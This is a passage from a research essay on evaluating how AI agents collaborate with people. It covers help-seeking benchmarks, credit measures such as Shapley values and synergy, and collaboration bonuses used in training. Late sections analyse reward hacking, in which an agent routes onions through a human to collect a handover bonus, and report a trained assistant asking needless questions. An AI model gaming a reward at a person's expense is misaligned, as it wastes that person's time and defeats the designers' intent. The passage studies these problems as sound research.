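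The failure analysis is more relevant to our question. Shao and colleagues found communication failures, such as not telling the user when a step was finished, in 65% of the sessions with real people. In one session, the agent kept running into the same error without asking for help. These models are all from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the failure categories are still useful for reading logs.

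*Kolab* is the most realistic of the five and the least controlled. Fifty professionals in 40 occupations each recorded two sessions of their own work, mostly with Claude. Of the 692 agent contributions the researchers labelled, the professionals adopted 66%, modified 19% and rejected 15%. Lawyers modified the largest share, 41%.

Asking well depends on predicting when the person will object, because an agent that expects a rejection can ask first. The recordings can test whether models have this skill, but they can't show whether the agent should have asked these professionals more, because nobody controlled how much better placed they were. The researchers showed models a recording up to the point where the agent delivered its work and had them predict whether the person would adopt, modify or reject it. The score is the average F1 over these three responses. A program that always predicts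 "adopt" is right 66% of the time but scores only 26.5%, because it never identifies a modification or a rejection.

GPT-6 Astra scored 51.3% on about half of the cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.2% on all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model that scored 39.1%, predicted "adopt" for 71% of the contributions that the professionals had rejected. An agent with such expectations would go ahead when it should check. Models were also poor at judging from the recording how satisfied the professionals were. GPT-6 Astra did best, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ratings.

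### Teammates who don't know that their facts matter

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark covers eight aspects of teamwork, two of which are relevant here. In the tests of sharing and seeking information, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it, so the model has to keep asking. In the tests of initiative, something needs doing but is nobody's job. Each of the 240 tasks runs in three versions: the model alone with all the facts, the model in a team where nothing goes wrong, and the model in a team with a problem. A model's score includes only the tasks it can solve alone with all the facts.

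This rule removes the explanation that makes Command R's result hard to interpret. It also gives each model a different set of tasks, and weaker models may get the easier ones. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how every model would have scored on the same set, and the ranking changed little.

The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the information tests on average, and seven open-weight models passed 30%. On the initiative tests, the averages were 73% and 16%. Models that failed either kind of test usually hadn't noticed the problem. They had mentioned it in at most a fifth of these failures, though a model may notice something without mentioning it. In an earlier round of the initiative tests, three closed models acted in 92% of runs on a quiet workday but only 72% when they had more work of their own.

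Another part of the benchmark tests for the opposite mistake, giving way to a teammate who isn't better placed. The model and a teammate divide supplies, and the model's instructions are to find the split with the highest combined value for both sides. The flagship models accepted a worse split in 6% of runs with an ordinary teammate and in 81% with one who pushed and threatened to walk away. A test that rewards only listening would miss this mistake. But no humans took part in any of these tests, so they don't show whether a model would ask a person the same questions or give way to one as readily.

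### How to build such a test for another job

None of these tests both varies who is better placed and hides it from the agent. The maze varies it but makes it visible, while HiL-Bench hides what is missing but includes no tasks where nothing is missing. An evaluator can combine the two by mixing tasks where the agent needs the human with tasks where it doesn't, without showing the agent which is which.

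For example, the agent and the translator who are translating descriptions of machine parts must use the same name for each part throughout. The evaluator prepares three versions of the job that differ only in where the approved name for a part can be found.

| Who is better placed | Where the approved name is | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| **The translator** | Only the translator knows it | Asks |
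| **Neither** | In one of 30 old manuals, which take about as long to search as an answer takes to arrive | Either |
| **The agent** | In a glossary in the project folder | Looks it up without asking |

The instructions and the text to translate should be identical in all three versions, so that the agent can't tell from the wording which one it has. The approved names for the first version must not appear anywhere the agent can search, including the web and records of earlier runs, so it is best to invent the part and its name. Evaluators are most likely to leave out the last version, in which asking is wasteful.

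Before testing the agent with the translator, the evaluator should run it alone. In the first version, the agent should fail without the name and succeed with it. In the last version, it should succeed without help. If it fails there, it may be asking the translator questions because it needs help rather than out of consideration.

Suppose the agent then does 40 jobs in the first version and 40 in the last, and asks for the name in 34 of the first group and 6 of the second. It asked in 85% of the jobs that required a question and 15% of those that didn't, so its selectivity is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. An agent that always asks or never asks has a selectivity of 0. By contrast, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 67% when half of the jobs require a question, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%.

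Jobs where neither party is better placed are worth reporting separately. They show the agent's habits when the choice makes little difference, and averaging them with the others can change the result, as it did for Command R.

Selectivity gives missed and needless questions equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. If each question takes two minutes of the translator's time and each wrong name takes 30 minutes to correct, the selective agent takes up 260 minutes over the 80 jobs: 80 for its 40 questions and 180 for the six names it got wrong. The agent that always asks takes up only 160, so it is the better colleague on this job even though it isn't selective at all. If each question takes more than four and a half minutes, the selective agent is better. An evaluator should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, say how serious each one is, and ideally vary the seriousness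 to see whether the agent adjusts.

HiL-Bench tells agents that a knowledgeable human is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something. Running the test again without that sentence would show whether an agent asks on its own initiative. Giving the agent more unrelated work would show whether it still notices gaps when it is busy. The evaluator should also check whether the approved name appears in the translation.

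Simulated translators are good enough for developing the test and rejecting weak agents. Kulveit and colleagues propose a similar division: cheap tests of the agent alone, then tests with substitutes for human partners, and tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. The real translators shouldn't be the people who designed the test. Some will take an hour to reply, and some will give the wrong name, so the evaluator needs to decide beforehand how long a good agent should wait and when it should question the answer.

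## Estimate how much of the result comes from the pair

An agent can ask a person the right questions and still produce nothing better than it would have alone. Researchers estimate how much each member of a team adds by comparing the team's result with the result when that member is missing or acts differently.

For example, an architect and an AI agent check building plans that contain 100 known mistakes. The architect alone finds 40, the agent alone finds 95, and together they find all 100. Suppose each finds the same mistakes when they work together as when they work alone. Then the architect finds 5 that the agent misses, the agent finds 60 that the architect misses, and both find the other 35.

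### Remove each member in turn

If the architect leaves, the team finds 5 fewer mistakes. If the agent leaves, it finds 60 fewer. Researchers who train teams of AI agents call this loss the difference reward:

difference reward of member i = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the team's result, a is what everyone did, a₋ᵢ is what everyone except i did, and cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing, that replaces i's own. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) traces the idea to Wolpert and Tumer in 1999.

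The two losses add up to only 65, because neither includes the 35 mistakes that both find. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides up the whole result. Each member's share is the amount they add when members join one at a time, averaged over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Architect adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Architect first** | 40 | 60 |
| **Agent first** | 5 | 95 |
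| **Average (Shapley value)** | 22.5 | 77.5 |

In effect, each party gets credit for the mistakes that only it finds plus half of the 35 that both find. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists four conditions, and only this division meets them all. The shares add up to the total, members who add the same to every possible team get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share for two jobs combined is the sum of its shares for each. These conditions are sensible for splitting a payment.

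The 5 is the right measure of whether the agent needs the architect, though, because the team finds 5 fewer mistakes when the architect leaves and the agent carries on. The 60 measures how much the architect needs the agent. The architect's Shapley value, 22.5, combines the 5 with what the architect can do alone. If the architect learned to find another 40 of the mistakes that the agent already finds, that value would rise to 42.5, but the agent alone would still miss only 5.

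The Shapley value can't distinguish total dependence from none. If two parties found all 100 together, each would get 50 whether neither could find anything alone or each could find all 100 alone. Removing one member would lose all 100 in the first case and none in the second.

Larger teams are harder to measure because the calculation needs a result for every possible subset of members. A team of ten, counting both people and agents, has 1,024 subsets.

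A loss of 5 still doesn't show that the architect and the agent cooperated, because they could have worked separately and merged their lists at the end.

### Decide what replaces the missing member

Most agents work differently alone than in a team. For the warehouse robot described earlier, removing the human packer lowers output by 36 orders an hour if the robot keeps running its team program, but raises it by 4 if the robot switches to its solo program. An evaluator should run both versions, because the first change measures the robot's dependence on the packer and the second measures the packer's contribution.

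The choice of default action causes similar trouble. If the evaluator "removes" a cook by making them stand still in a narrow kitchen, the cook may block the agent, and the loss will include the effect of that obstruction. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the aristocrat utility, which instead compares a member's action with the average result of the actions that member would normally take. This avoids picking a default but changes what the number means. A human who always passes onions scores zero, because the action is never better than usual, even if the agent couldn't cook without it.

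For teams of language models, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) replaces one member's message with a "no-op" that contributes nothing and reruns the turn. As with the blocked messages discussed earlier, the others may do worse partly because they are not used to a teammate contributing nothing.

Removing a member can also hide a contribution that their partner wasted. Suppose a human lifts one end of a sofa and the robot never lifts the other. The sofa doesn't move with or without the human, so the human's difference reward is zero. Moghaddasi mentions a method called D++ that handles such tasks by adding imagined copies of a member instead of removing one. When the member is human, an evaluator could replace the robot with a cooperative partner and see whether the same lifting moves the sofa.

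In a simulation, a researcher can at least make the comparison precise. Moghaddasi built a simulated wildfire that eight firefighting units try to contain. The program can save any moment and replay from there without one unit's work but with the same random events, so luck doesn't affect the difference. If two units treat the same ground in the same way, neither gets credit, because the other's work would have been enough.

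Replacing the replays with a model that predicts what would have happened can greatly overstate the credit for individual actions. Moghaddasi tested four neural networks trained to make these predictions. They accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. The effect of one action is so small compared with the whole result that a minor error in predicting the result can outweigh it.

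Researchers can't replay a session with a person under the same random events, so studies with people need many sessions. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across sessions, reliably detecting a 5-point loss takes about 250 sessions with the human and 250 without.

### Separate a person's ability alone from their ability with AI

People also differ in skill, and questions differ in difficulty. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) separates these factors in existing data from 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

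Their method is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. It models the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), as ability minus difficulty:

alone: log-odds = θᵢ − βⱼ

with AI: log-odds = κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Each person has a solo ability θ and a separate ability with AI, κ. Each question has a difficulty β, which changes by γ when the AI is available. The log-odds of a correct answer are ability minus difficulty. For example, a person with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 1. If that person's κ is 1.5 and the question's γ is −0.5, the difficulty with AI is 0.5, so the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, a 73% chance.

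On average, people working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16.

These gains show how much the AI improved people's scores, but not how much people improved the AI's. Adding the gains to the 55.5% suggests that people improved on GPT-4o's own score by less than 10 points and on Llama's by about 30, even though Llama helped people less than GPT-4o did.

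A model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted unseen answers better than a model with one ability per person. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or at 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to estimate. People who do best alone therefore tend to be among the best with AI, but not always. Riedl and Weidmann don't rank individuals, and three answers would be too few to do so.

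People also improved on questions that the AI "could not solve alone", meaning those it got right no more than half the time. The gain was 0.80 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance into 69%, compared with 1.40 on questions the AI could solve. Copying could explain part of the 0.80 gain, because an AI that is right 40% of the time will sometimes give the person the answer.

A more detailed version of the model gives better evidence. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than if they had always followed the more accurate partner. People with high collaborative ability did 7 points better than if the pair had been right whenever either partner would have been right alone. So at least some people got more from the conversation than a choice between their own answer and the AI's.

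### A pair can gain just by choosing whose answer to keep

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation before answering but couldn't ask it anything. The tasks were judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

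| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Book reviews** | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| **Beer reviews** | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| **LSAT questions** | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The pairs beat both members on all three tasks, yet they did worse than people alone on each of the 23 items the AI got wrong. Their gains came from following the AI when it was right. On book reviews, they achieved 38% of the gain they would have made by following the AI only when it was right and otherwise doing as well as people alone. They achieved 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the LSAT. The LSAT result may depend on the 20 questions used, since the estimated advantage on similar questions is 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1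 to 9.9.

This AI showed everyone the same fixed answers, so it could not have responded to anyone. A pair can therefore outperform either member working alone even if the AI does not respond to the human.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) distinguishes picking one party's answer from exchanging information, which can produce an answer neither party first proposed. Riedl and Weidmann also count a good choice between two answers as synergy. That is reasonable for measuring whether the pair is useful, but a study of how the agent treats the human should report gains from choosing an answer separately from gains from exchanging information.

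Choosing well also gets harder as the AI improves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a program chose between a human's answer and GPT-5-mini's according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect chooser would have reached just under 78%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament to predict how new ventures would do, in which combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's brought no improvement over the model alone. The human and the AI could not talk to each other in either test, so these results don't rule out gains from conversation.

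### Does only the human adapt?

Riedl and Weidmann read their results as a sign that the human adapts to the AI but the AI doesn't yet adapt to the human. Part of their argument is that, after accounting for people's collaborative ability and the questions' difficulty, they found no sign that particular people did unusually well or badly with AI on particular questions. They would expect more such cases if the human and the AI were both developing an understanding of each other.

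The evidence about the human's contribution is fairly good. A language model rated people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind (the ability to reason about what someone else knows and wants), such as "I'm a beginner in physics." People with higher ratings did better with AI but had no clear advantage alone. The same person also got better replies on questions where their messages were rated higher than usual. The original ratings counted greetings and thanks, but a narrower version without these produced the same pattern. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified message might get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knows.

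The evidence about the AI's side is much weaker, because nobody directly measured how the AI adapted. A chatbot that adapted equally well to everyone would also produce a steady benefit. The study could also have missed fairly large differences, since nobody answered the same question with AI more than once. When Riedl and Weidmann simulated people who benefited differently on easy and hard questions, their test reliably detected the effect only if its variance was more than 16% of the variance in the steady benefit. In the paper's detailed discussion, they call the one-sided explanation only "one interpretation consistent with" the results.

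The claim also can't mean that chatbots don't react to people, because small edits to a person's message changed the coach's advice a lot in the replays of board-game coaching described earlier. To test for adaptation in a stronger sense, a researcher could keep the question the same, vary what the person has revealed about their knowledge, and check whether the chatbot's explanation changes to suit them.

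### Information that only the two together provide

Removing a member requires extra runs. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, needs only a record of what each party did and how things turned out. It splits the mutual information between the parties' actions and the result into these parts:

- **Unique information** comes from one party's action and not from the other's.
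- **Redundant information** is available from either party's action.
- **Synergistic information** is available only from both actions together.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or rule. A lock has two switches, one for the human and one for the agent, and opens only if exactly one switch is up. Each party sets its switch at random. If you see only one switch, whichever it is, the lock is still equally likely to be open or shut, so you have learned nothing. If you see both, you have one bit (0.693 nats) of information about whether the lock is open, all of it synergistic.

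If the two switches always matched and the lock opened when both were up, the bit would be redundant. If only the agent's switch were wired to the lock, the bit would be unique to the agent.

Write H for the human's action, A for the agent's and Y for the result. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) sets out the rules that the parts must follow:

I(H, A; Y) = redundant + unique to H + unique to A + synergistic

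I(H; Y) = redundant + unique to H

I(A; Y) = redundant + unique to A

That makes three equations for four unknowns. The equations determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, but researchers have to add a definition to calculate either one separately. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) found no consensus on which definition was best, and *Quantifying unique information* (2013) proposed one that Riedl and Weidmann now use. Two studies that use different definitions can therefore report different amounts of synergy for the same data.

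Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to support any claim of synergy with this kind of analysis. That would make such claims easier to dispute. But the analysis doesn't show that working together helped, because a pair whose actions combine to produce predictably bad results would also get a high score. If we rewire the lock to open only when the switches match, every success becomes a failure and the synergy is still one bit.

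### Synergy in Hanabi

Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2023) used synergy to measure cooperation in the card game Hanabi. They recorded one player's action (giving a hint, discarding a card or playing one), the next player's action, and whether that second action led to a point, no point or an error. They then calculated how much of the information about the outcome was synergistic.

The players were five programs that followed fixed rules, and each experiment ran for 1,000 games. Synergy rose with the average score both when each program played with a copy of itself and when the best program played with the others. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.99, respectively, but each is based on only a handful of pairings. Wollstadt and colleagues concede that the measure adds little in this game because the score already reflects cooperation. A better test would use a kitchen where cooperation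 is optional and pairs with equal scores work in very different ways.

The measure can also show which partner benefits from the other. When a strong program played with a weak one, synergy was higher for the outcomes of the weak program's turns. Wollstadt and colleagues interpret this as one-sided cooperation towards the weaker player. They left tests with people to future work.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to people who answered each question first alone and then with AI. They found positive synergy between the person's first answer and the AI's accuracy on the question. But people who choose at random between their own answer and the AI's would produce synergy too, so Riedl and Weidmann looked at the 1,395 cases where one party was right and the other wrong. They added the rate at which people kept their own correct answers to the rate at which they adopted the AI's correct answers.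 This sum is 1 for someone who always keeps their own answer (1 + 0) and for someone who tosses a coin (0.5 + 0.5). The actual sum was 1.47, which suggests that people could often tell who was right but isn't evidence that they came up with new answers.

### Solo scores are less fixed than they look

People may work differently when they expect help from the AI, which would distort all the comparisons with a solo baseline. They may give a careless first answer if they expect help in a minute, and try harder if they know there is none. An evaluator could withdraw the AI with a warning in some sessions and without one in others, to see how much of the loss in performance comes from people having no time to adjust.

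The order of the tasks also matters. Riedl and Weidmann's participants always worked alone first, so practice could have inflated their results with AI. But another group answered two sets of questions alone before using the AI. They did slightly worse on the second set, probably because they were tired, so the order may have made the AI look a little less helpful than it was.

Ceiling effects are harder to correct for. Someone who gets 90% alone can gain at most 10 points, while someone who gets 40% can gain up to 60. This partly explains why weaker participants benefited most and why the gap between participants shrank when they used AI.

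The AI's own score also limits how much a person can add. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and current models would probably answer nearly all these questions correctly. If an AI alone gets 98%, a person can add at most 2 points, however well the two work together. So the 16- and 24-point gains don't estimate how much people gain with today's models, or how much today's models depend on people.

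Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, define the AI floor as the success rate of someone who submits the AI's output unchanged. They calculate that a floor of c reduces what a question reveals about a person to a fraction 1 − c/P, where P is the person's chance of success with the AI. With a floor of 71% and a chance of success of 80%, only 11% remains. They recommend measuring the floor before using a question and again whenever the model changes.

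### Why the average pair does worse than its better member

Riedl and Weidmann's results look surprising next to the largest reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

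Pairs beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better alone, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI when the AI was better alone. One experiment that used the same design for different tasks found both patterns. In classifying birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI got 73% and the pair got 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73% and the pair got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

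The Llama result fits this pattern, since people were better than Llama and the pairs gained. The pairs also improved on GPT-4o even though it was better than people, which doesn't fit. This may be because people could question GPT-4o in conversation instead of just accepting or rejecting its advice, but one dataset isn't enough to tell.

Even with generative AI, human-AI pairs still do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Pairs again did better than humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that included the AI's solo score, pairs did worse than the better member by 0.35 standard deviations. Pairs that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though other differences between the studies could explain this. The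 researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the losses in the first review may also arise because many experiments give people little chance to learn how to work with the AI. If so, the average describes beginners more than experienced pairs.

Neither review shows how often agents bypass people. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the AI couldn't finish the job alone. The reviews also require solo scores, so the 2024 review excluded tasks that one party can't do alone, which are the ones where the pair matters most.

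Even a pair that beats both its members may not be worth having. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor performers can do better together than either does alone and still perform poorly, and that the comparison leaves out the time and effort the collaboration takes. If the architect spends three days finding the five mistakes the agent missed, the team should know whether those mistakes were serious, such as missing fire exits, or minor, such as misspelled labels.

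## Use the measure as a training signal

An evaluator who finds that an agent bypasses people may want to add the measure to the agent's reward to train it to involve them. But the agent can also learn to raise its score in ways that help nobody, so a measure that was informative about existing agents may be a poor guide to agents trained to increase it.

### A bonus for each handover

Biswas and colleagues tried this with three of the methods whose agents they had tested, FCP, MEP and HSP. They changed the training reward to

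training reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive handovers

where a handover is constructive if it contributes to the goal and doesn't merely pass an object back and forth. They trained agents for 5 million timesteps with this reward and others for just as long with the task reward alone. With the bonus, constructive handovers rose throughout training for all three methods. Without it, they barely changed. Task reward stayed about the same either way.

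This fits the idea that agents work alone partly because they rarely discover passing during training. The bonus was also probably small. If each handover counts as one and a soup earns the usual 20 points, a soup made from three passed onions earns 20.9 points. But more passing did not produce more soups, even though Biswas and colleagues describe passing as the more efficient strategy.

They call the experiment preliminary and report only training curves. They don't report pairing the retrained agents with people, so we don't know whether people would find these agents more responsive, or whether the agents would leave fewer of people's onions on the counter. The count combines handovers in both directions, so the extra ones may all have gone from the agent to its partner. Repeating the student study with both versions of each agent would answer these questions.

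### Earning the bonus by wasting the human's time

Suppose an agent can make a soup alone in 60 steps. It could instead put each onion in front of the human, who carries it to the pot and later serves the soup. The human is badly placed for this, so each soup takes 75 steps. The two strategies earn the following in 600 steps:

| Strategy | Soups | Task reward | Handovers | Total with a bonus of 0.3 | Total with a bonus of 2 |
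|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent works alone** | 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| **Agent routes every onion through the human** | 8 | 160 | 24 | 167.2 | 208 |

A bonus of 0.3 is too small for the detour to increase the agent's reward, but with any bonus above 1.67, the agent earns more by making the human do unnecessary work.

The non-looping rule detects only some versions of this trick. It would discard the handovers if the human gave each onion back for the agent to cook. But here every onion moves in only one direction and ends up in a soup, so all 24 handovers are constructive.

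A penalty per handover can remove the incentive for the detour. With a bonus of 2, any penalty above a third of a point is enough. However, a flat penalty is equivalent to a smaller bonus, so it discourages useful handovers just as much. A penalty on the human's effort would be better, for example one for each step the human spends carrying the onion.

A test that removes the human would make the agent look even better. If the agent kept putting onions on the counter, nobody would cook them and the team would lose all 160 points, so the agent does depend on the human. The solo baseline shows the problem, because the agent could have earned 200 points alone.

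An evaluator could also detect this by measuring selectivity in new kitchens, some with the human closer to the pot and some with the agent closer. An agent that passes 95% of its onions in both kinds has a selectivity of zero. The kitchens need to be new because an agent could have learned separately what to do in each training kitchen.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* reports repeated exchanges between agents, which are a cruder version of this problem. Agents earned a bonus whenever one put down an item and another picked it up soon afterwards, whether or not this helped to make a soup. The bonus didn't reliably improve the score, and results varied widely between training runs, with some agents largely ignoring it.

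### Assistants that ask too many questions

Language models can develop a similar habit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to help a simulated user who didn't always provide all the necessary information at the start. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for needless follow-ups and for asking for clarification instead of answering. Tests on the original tasks might have missed the problem, because some of those tasks required questions.

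Penalties can also remove useful questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), an agent earned 0.05 for a good interaction and lost 0.1 or 0.5 for questions that took the user moderate or high effort. Compared with training without this reward and these penalties, the average number of questions fell from 4.65 to 1.10, and the share of good ones rose from 51% to 93%. But the number of good questions also fell, from 2.39 to 1.02, so the change is an improvement only if the missing questions weren't needed.

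The reward can also depend on whether the agent needs to ask. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) adds 0.5 when a model asks about a problem with missing information and subtracts 0.5 when it asks about one it could answer. If half the problems have missing information, always asking and never asking both average zero from this term, while asking only when necessary averages 0.25. But the model gets the 0.5 even if its final answer is wrong, so a poor question may earn as much as a good one. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) avoids this by rewarding the new information a question brings. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines the two ideas by scoring how informative each question is and adding a bonus of 0.30 for asking when the request is ambiguous.

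### Reward influence only when the team gains

Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for influencing what others do, whether or not the influence helps. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents hunt prey. One agent moves aside, which helps a teammate reach a better position several steps later. Another cuts in front of a teammate and forces it onto a worse route. A reward for immediate influence could favour the second agent over the first.

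Their method works as follows:

1. Take one moment from training, including what every agent did.
2. Use a learned model of the game to predict the next few steps, usually three.
3. Repeat the prediction with 64 alternative actions for one agent, keeping the others' first actions the same. After that, all the agents follow their current policies, so they can react.
4. Measure how far the teammates' predicted positions and other features differ between the actual and alternative futures. The average difference is the action's effect.
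5. Check whether the step went better for the team than expected. This is the advantage: the task reward for the step, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one.
6. Convert the advantage into a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the step went better.

The agent's bonus is then

bonus = constant × gate × effect

Yu and colleagues compared MAGIC with an earlier influence reward that looks only one step ahead. In three simple movement games, MAGIC's final returns were 26.9% better on average. In six StarCraft battles, MAGIC won 86.0% of games and the earlier method won 78.1%. On three of these maps, removing the gate lowered MAGIC's average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%, and looking only one step ahead lowered it to 82.5%. Looking ten steps ahead lowered it to 68.2%, because the model's predictions became too inaccurate to separate large effects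 from small ones.

The gate only partly blocks harmful influence. It is a smooth curve, so it still lets through half the bonus on an average step and 27% on a step one standard deviation below average. It would also do little to prevent the onion detour. Once the agent has settled into the detour, the value estimates will reflect the slower pace, so the detour no longer counts as worse than expected. And because the gate depends on how the whole team does at each step, an agent can collect a bonus for getting in one teammate's way just as another scores.

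Keeping the bonus small limits its effect more firmly. Yu and colleagues prove that the bonus can't change which policy is best if its maximum total is less than the best policy's lead over every other policy. This condition is hard to meet. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum bonus of 0.1 per step for each agent, the total could reach 20 points, the value of one soup.

All of MAGIC's teammates are artificial and train together, so the results don't show how its agents would work with people or unfamiliar agents. The bonus also rewards influence rather than responsiveness, so an agent could earn it by steering a human around the kitchen without reacting to what the human does.

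*Beyond Partner Diversity* offers some evidence from people. It first trains a group of teams with a bonus for actions that make a teammate's useful next move more likely within four steps. It then trains the final agent with members of those teams and rewards it for moving play towards the patterns of the stronger teams. Ten people each played with this agent in three kitchens. In the kitchen that required a long chain of passes, they averaged 251.4 points with it, against 217.0 with an MEP agent. But the main outcome was the score, which doesn't show whether the agent had become more responsive.

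### Reward control over one's own future

A designer can reward an agent for keeping its own options open rather than for changing what others do. Empowerment measures those options as the maximum mutual information between the agent's next actions and its later state. It is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different futures. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents by treating the other agents' actions as noise that interferes with each agent's control.

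Shah and colleagues tested it on two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, with each agent controlling one pendulum and maximising its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to hold its own pendulum upright and restrict the weaker one. When they were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top. The researchers then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The agent receiving help could then get its pendulum upright with less power than before.

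A simulated flock of 125 agents, each maximising its own empowerment, split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Flying in a common direction would have left each agent with less control over its own heading.

These experiments had no task reward and no human participants, so they only suggest what might happen in a human-AI team. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment might learn to avoid relying on the human, whose actions count as interference in the formula. Rewarding the agent for the human's empowerment seems more promising, but the agent might still bypass the human. It could leave the human plenty of options by staying out of the way, yet never use anything the human provided.

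### Change the training partners instead

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) keeps the task reward and changes who the agent trains with, so there is no bonus to exploit. In its kitchen task, each of the three recipes needs one ingredient from each cook's side. The cooks can't talk, so they must agree on a recipe by watching each other.

Training has three levels:

- **Level 0** cooks follow fixed, hand-designed policies and don't adapt.
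- **Level 1** cooks train with level 0 cooks, so they learn to work out which recipe their partner is making and join in.
- **Level 2** is the final agent. It trains with level 1 cooks, so its partners adapt to what it does.

The cooks at each level stop learning before the next level starts, so the two levels can't invent a private code together. When agents learned at the same time, they succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with new ones.

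The NestRL agent succeeded in 82% of games with adaptive partners it hadn't met, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. Five other designs also did better with nested training. Level 1 cooks had learned to choose a recipe after their partner, and did so in 85.5% of games. The level 2 agent had learned to choose first, which keeps both cooks from waiting for each other.

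Twenty-five people then played with NestRL and with PACE, an earlier method trained in its original way. They delivered 79.6% of dishes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. They also rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, compared with 2.56) and more proactive, though the difference in proactiveness was not statistically significant. Nested training had raised PACE's success rate with artificial partners from 56% to 83%, so the study would have been more informative if people had also played with the retrained PACE.

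This is the best evidence so far that a change in training can make people experience an agent as more adaptive. But the kitchen requires cooperation, so the study can't show whether NestRL would bypass someone it didn't need. The agent had also learned mainly to lead, so the people may have done much of the adapting. Deliveries with NestRL improved over the five games of a round while those with PACE stayed flat, but learning by either the people or the agent could explain that.

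A harder version with artificial partners gives more direct evidence, because each partner could make only some of the recipes. The agent usually picked up an ingredient and held it while its partner reacted. If the partner couldn't use that ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of games. Some of this switching may have been habit, because the agent also tried ingredients for different types of partner in 56% of games with a partner that never did anything. The agent's timing is stronger evidence that it responded to its partner. In 97.5% of the games where it put an ingredient on the shared plate, it did so only after its partner had picked up or chopped something that showed what the partner could make.

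### Keep a separate measure for evaluation

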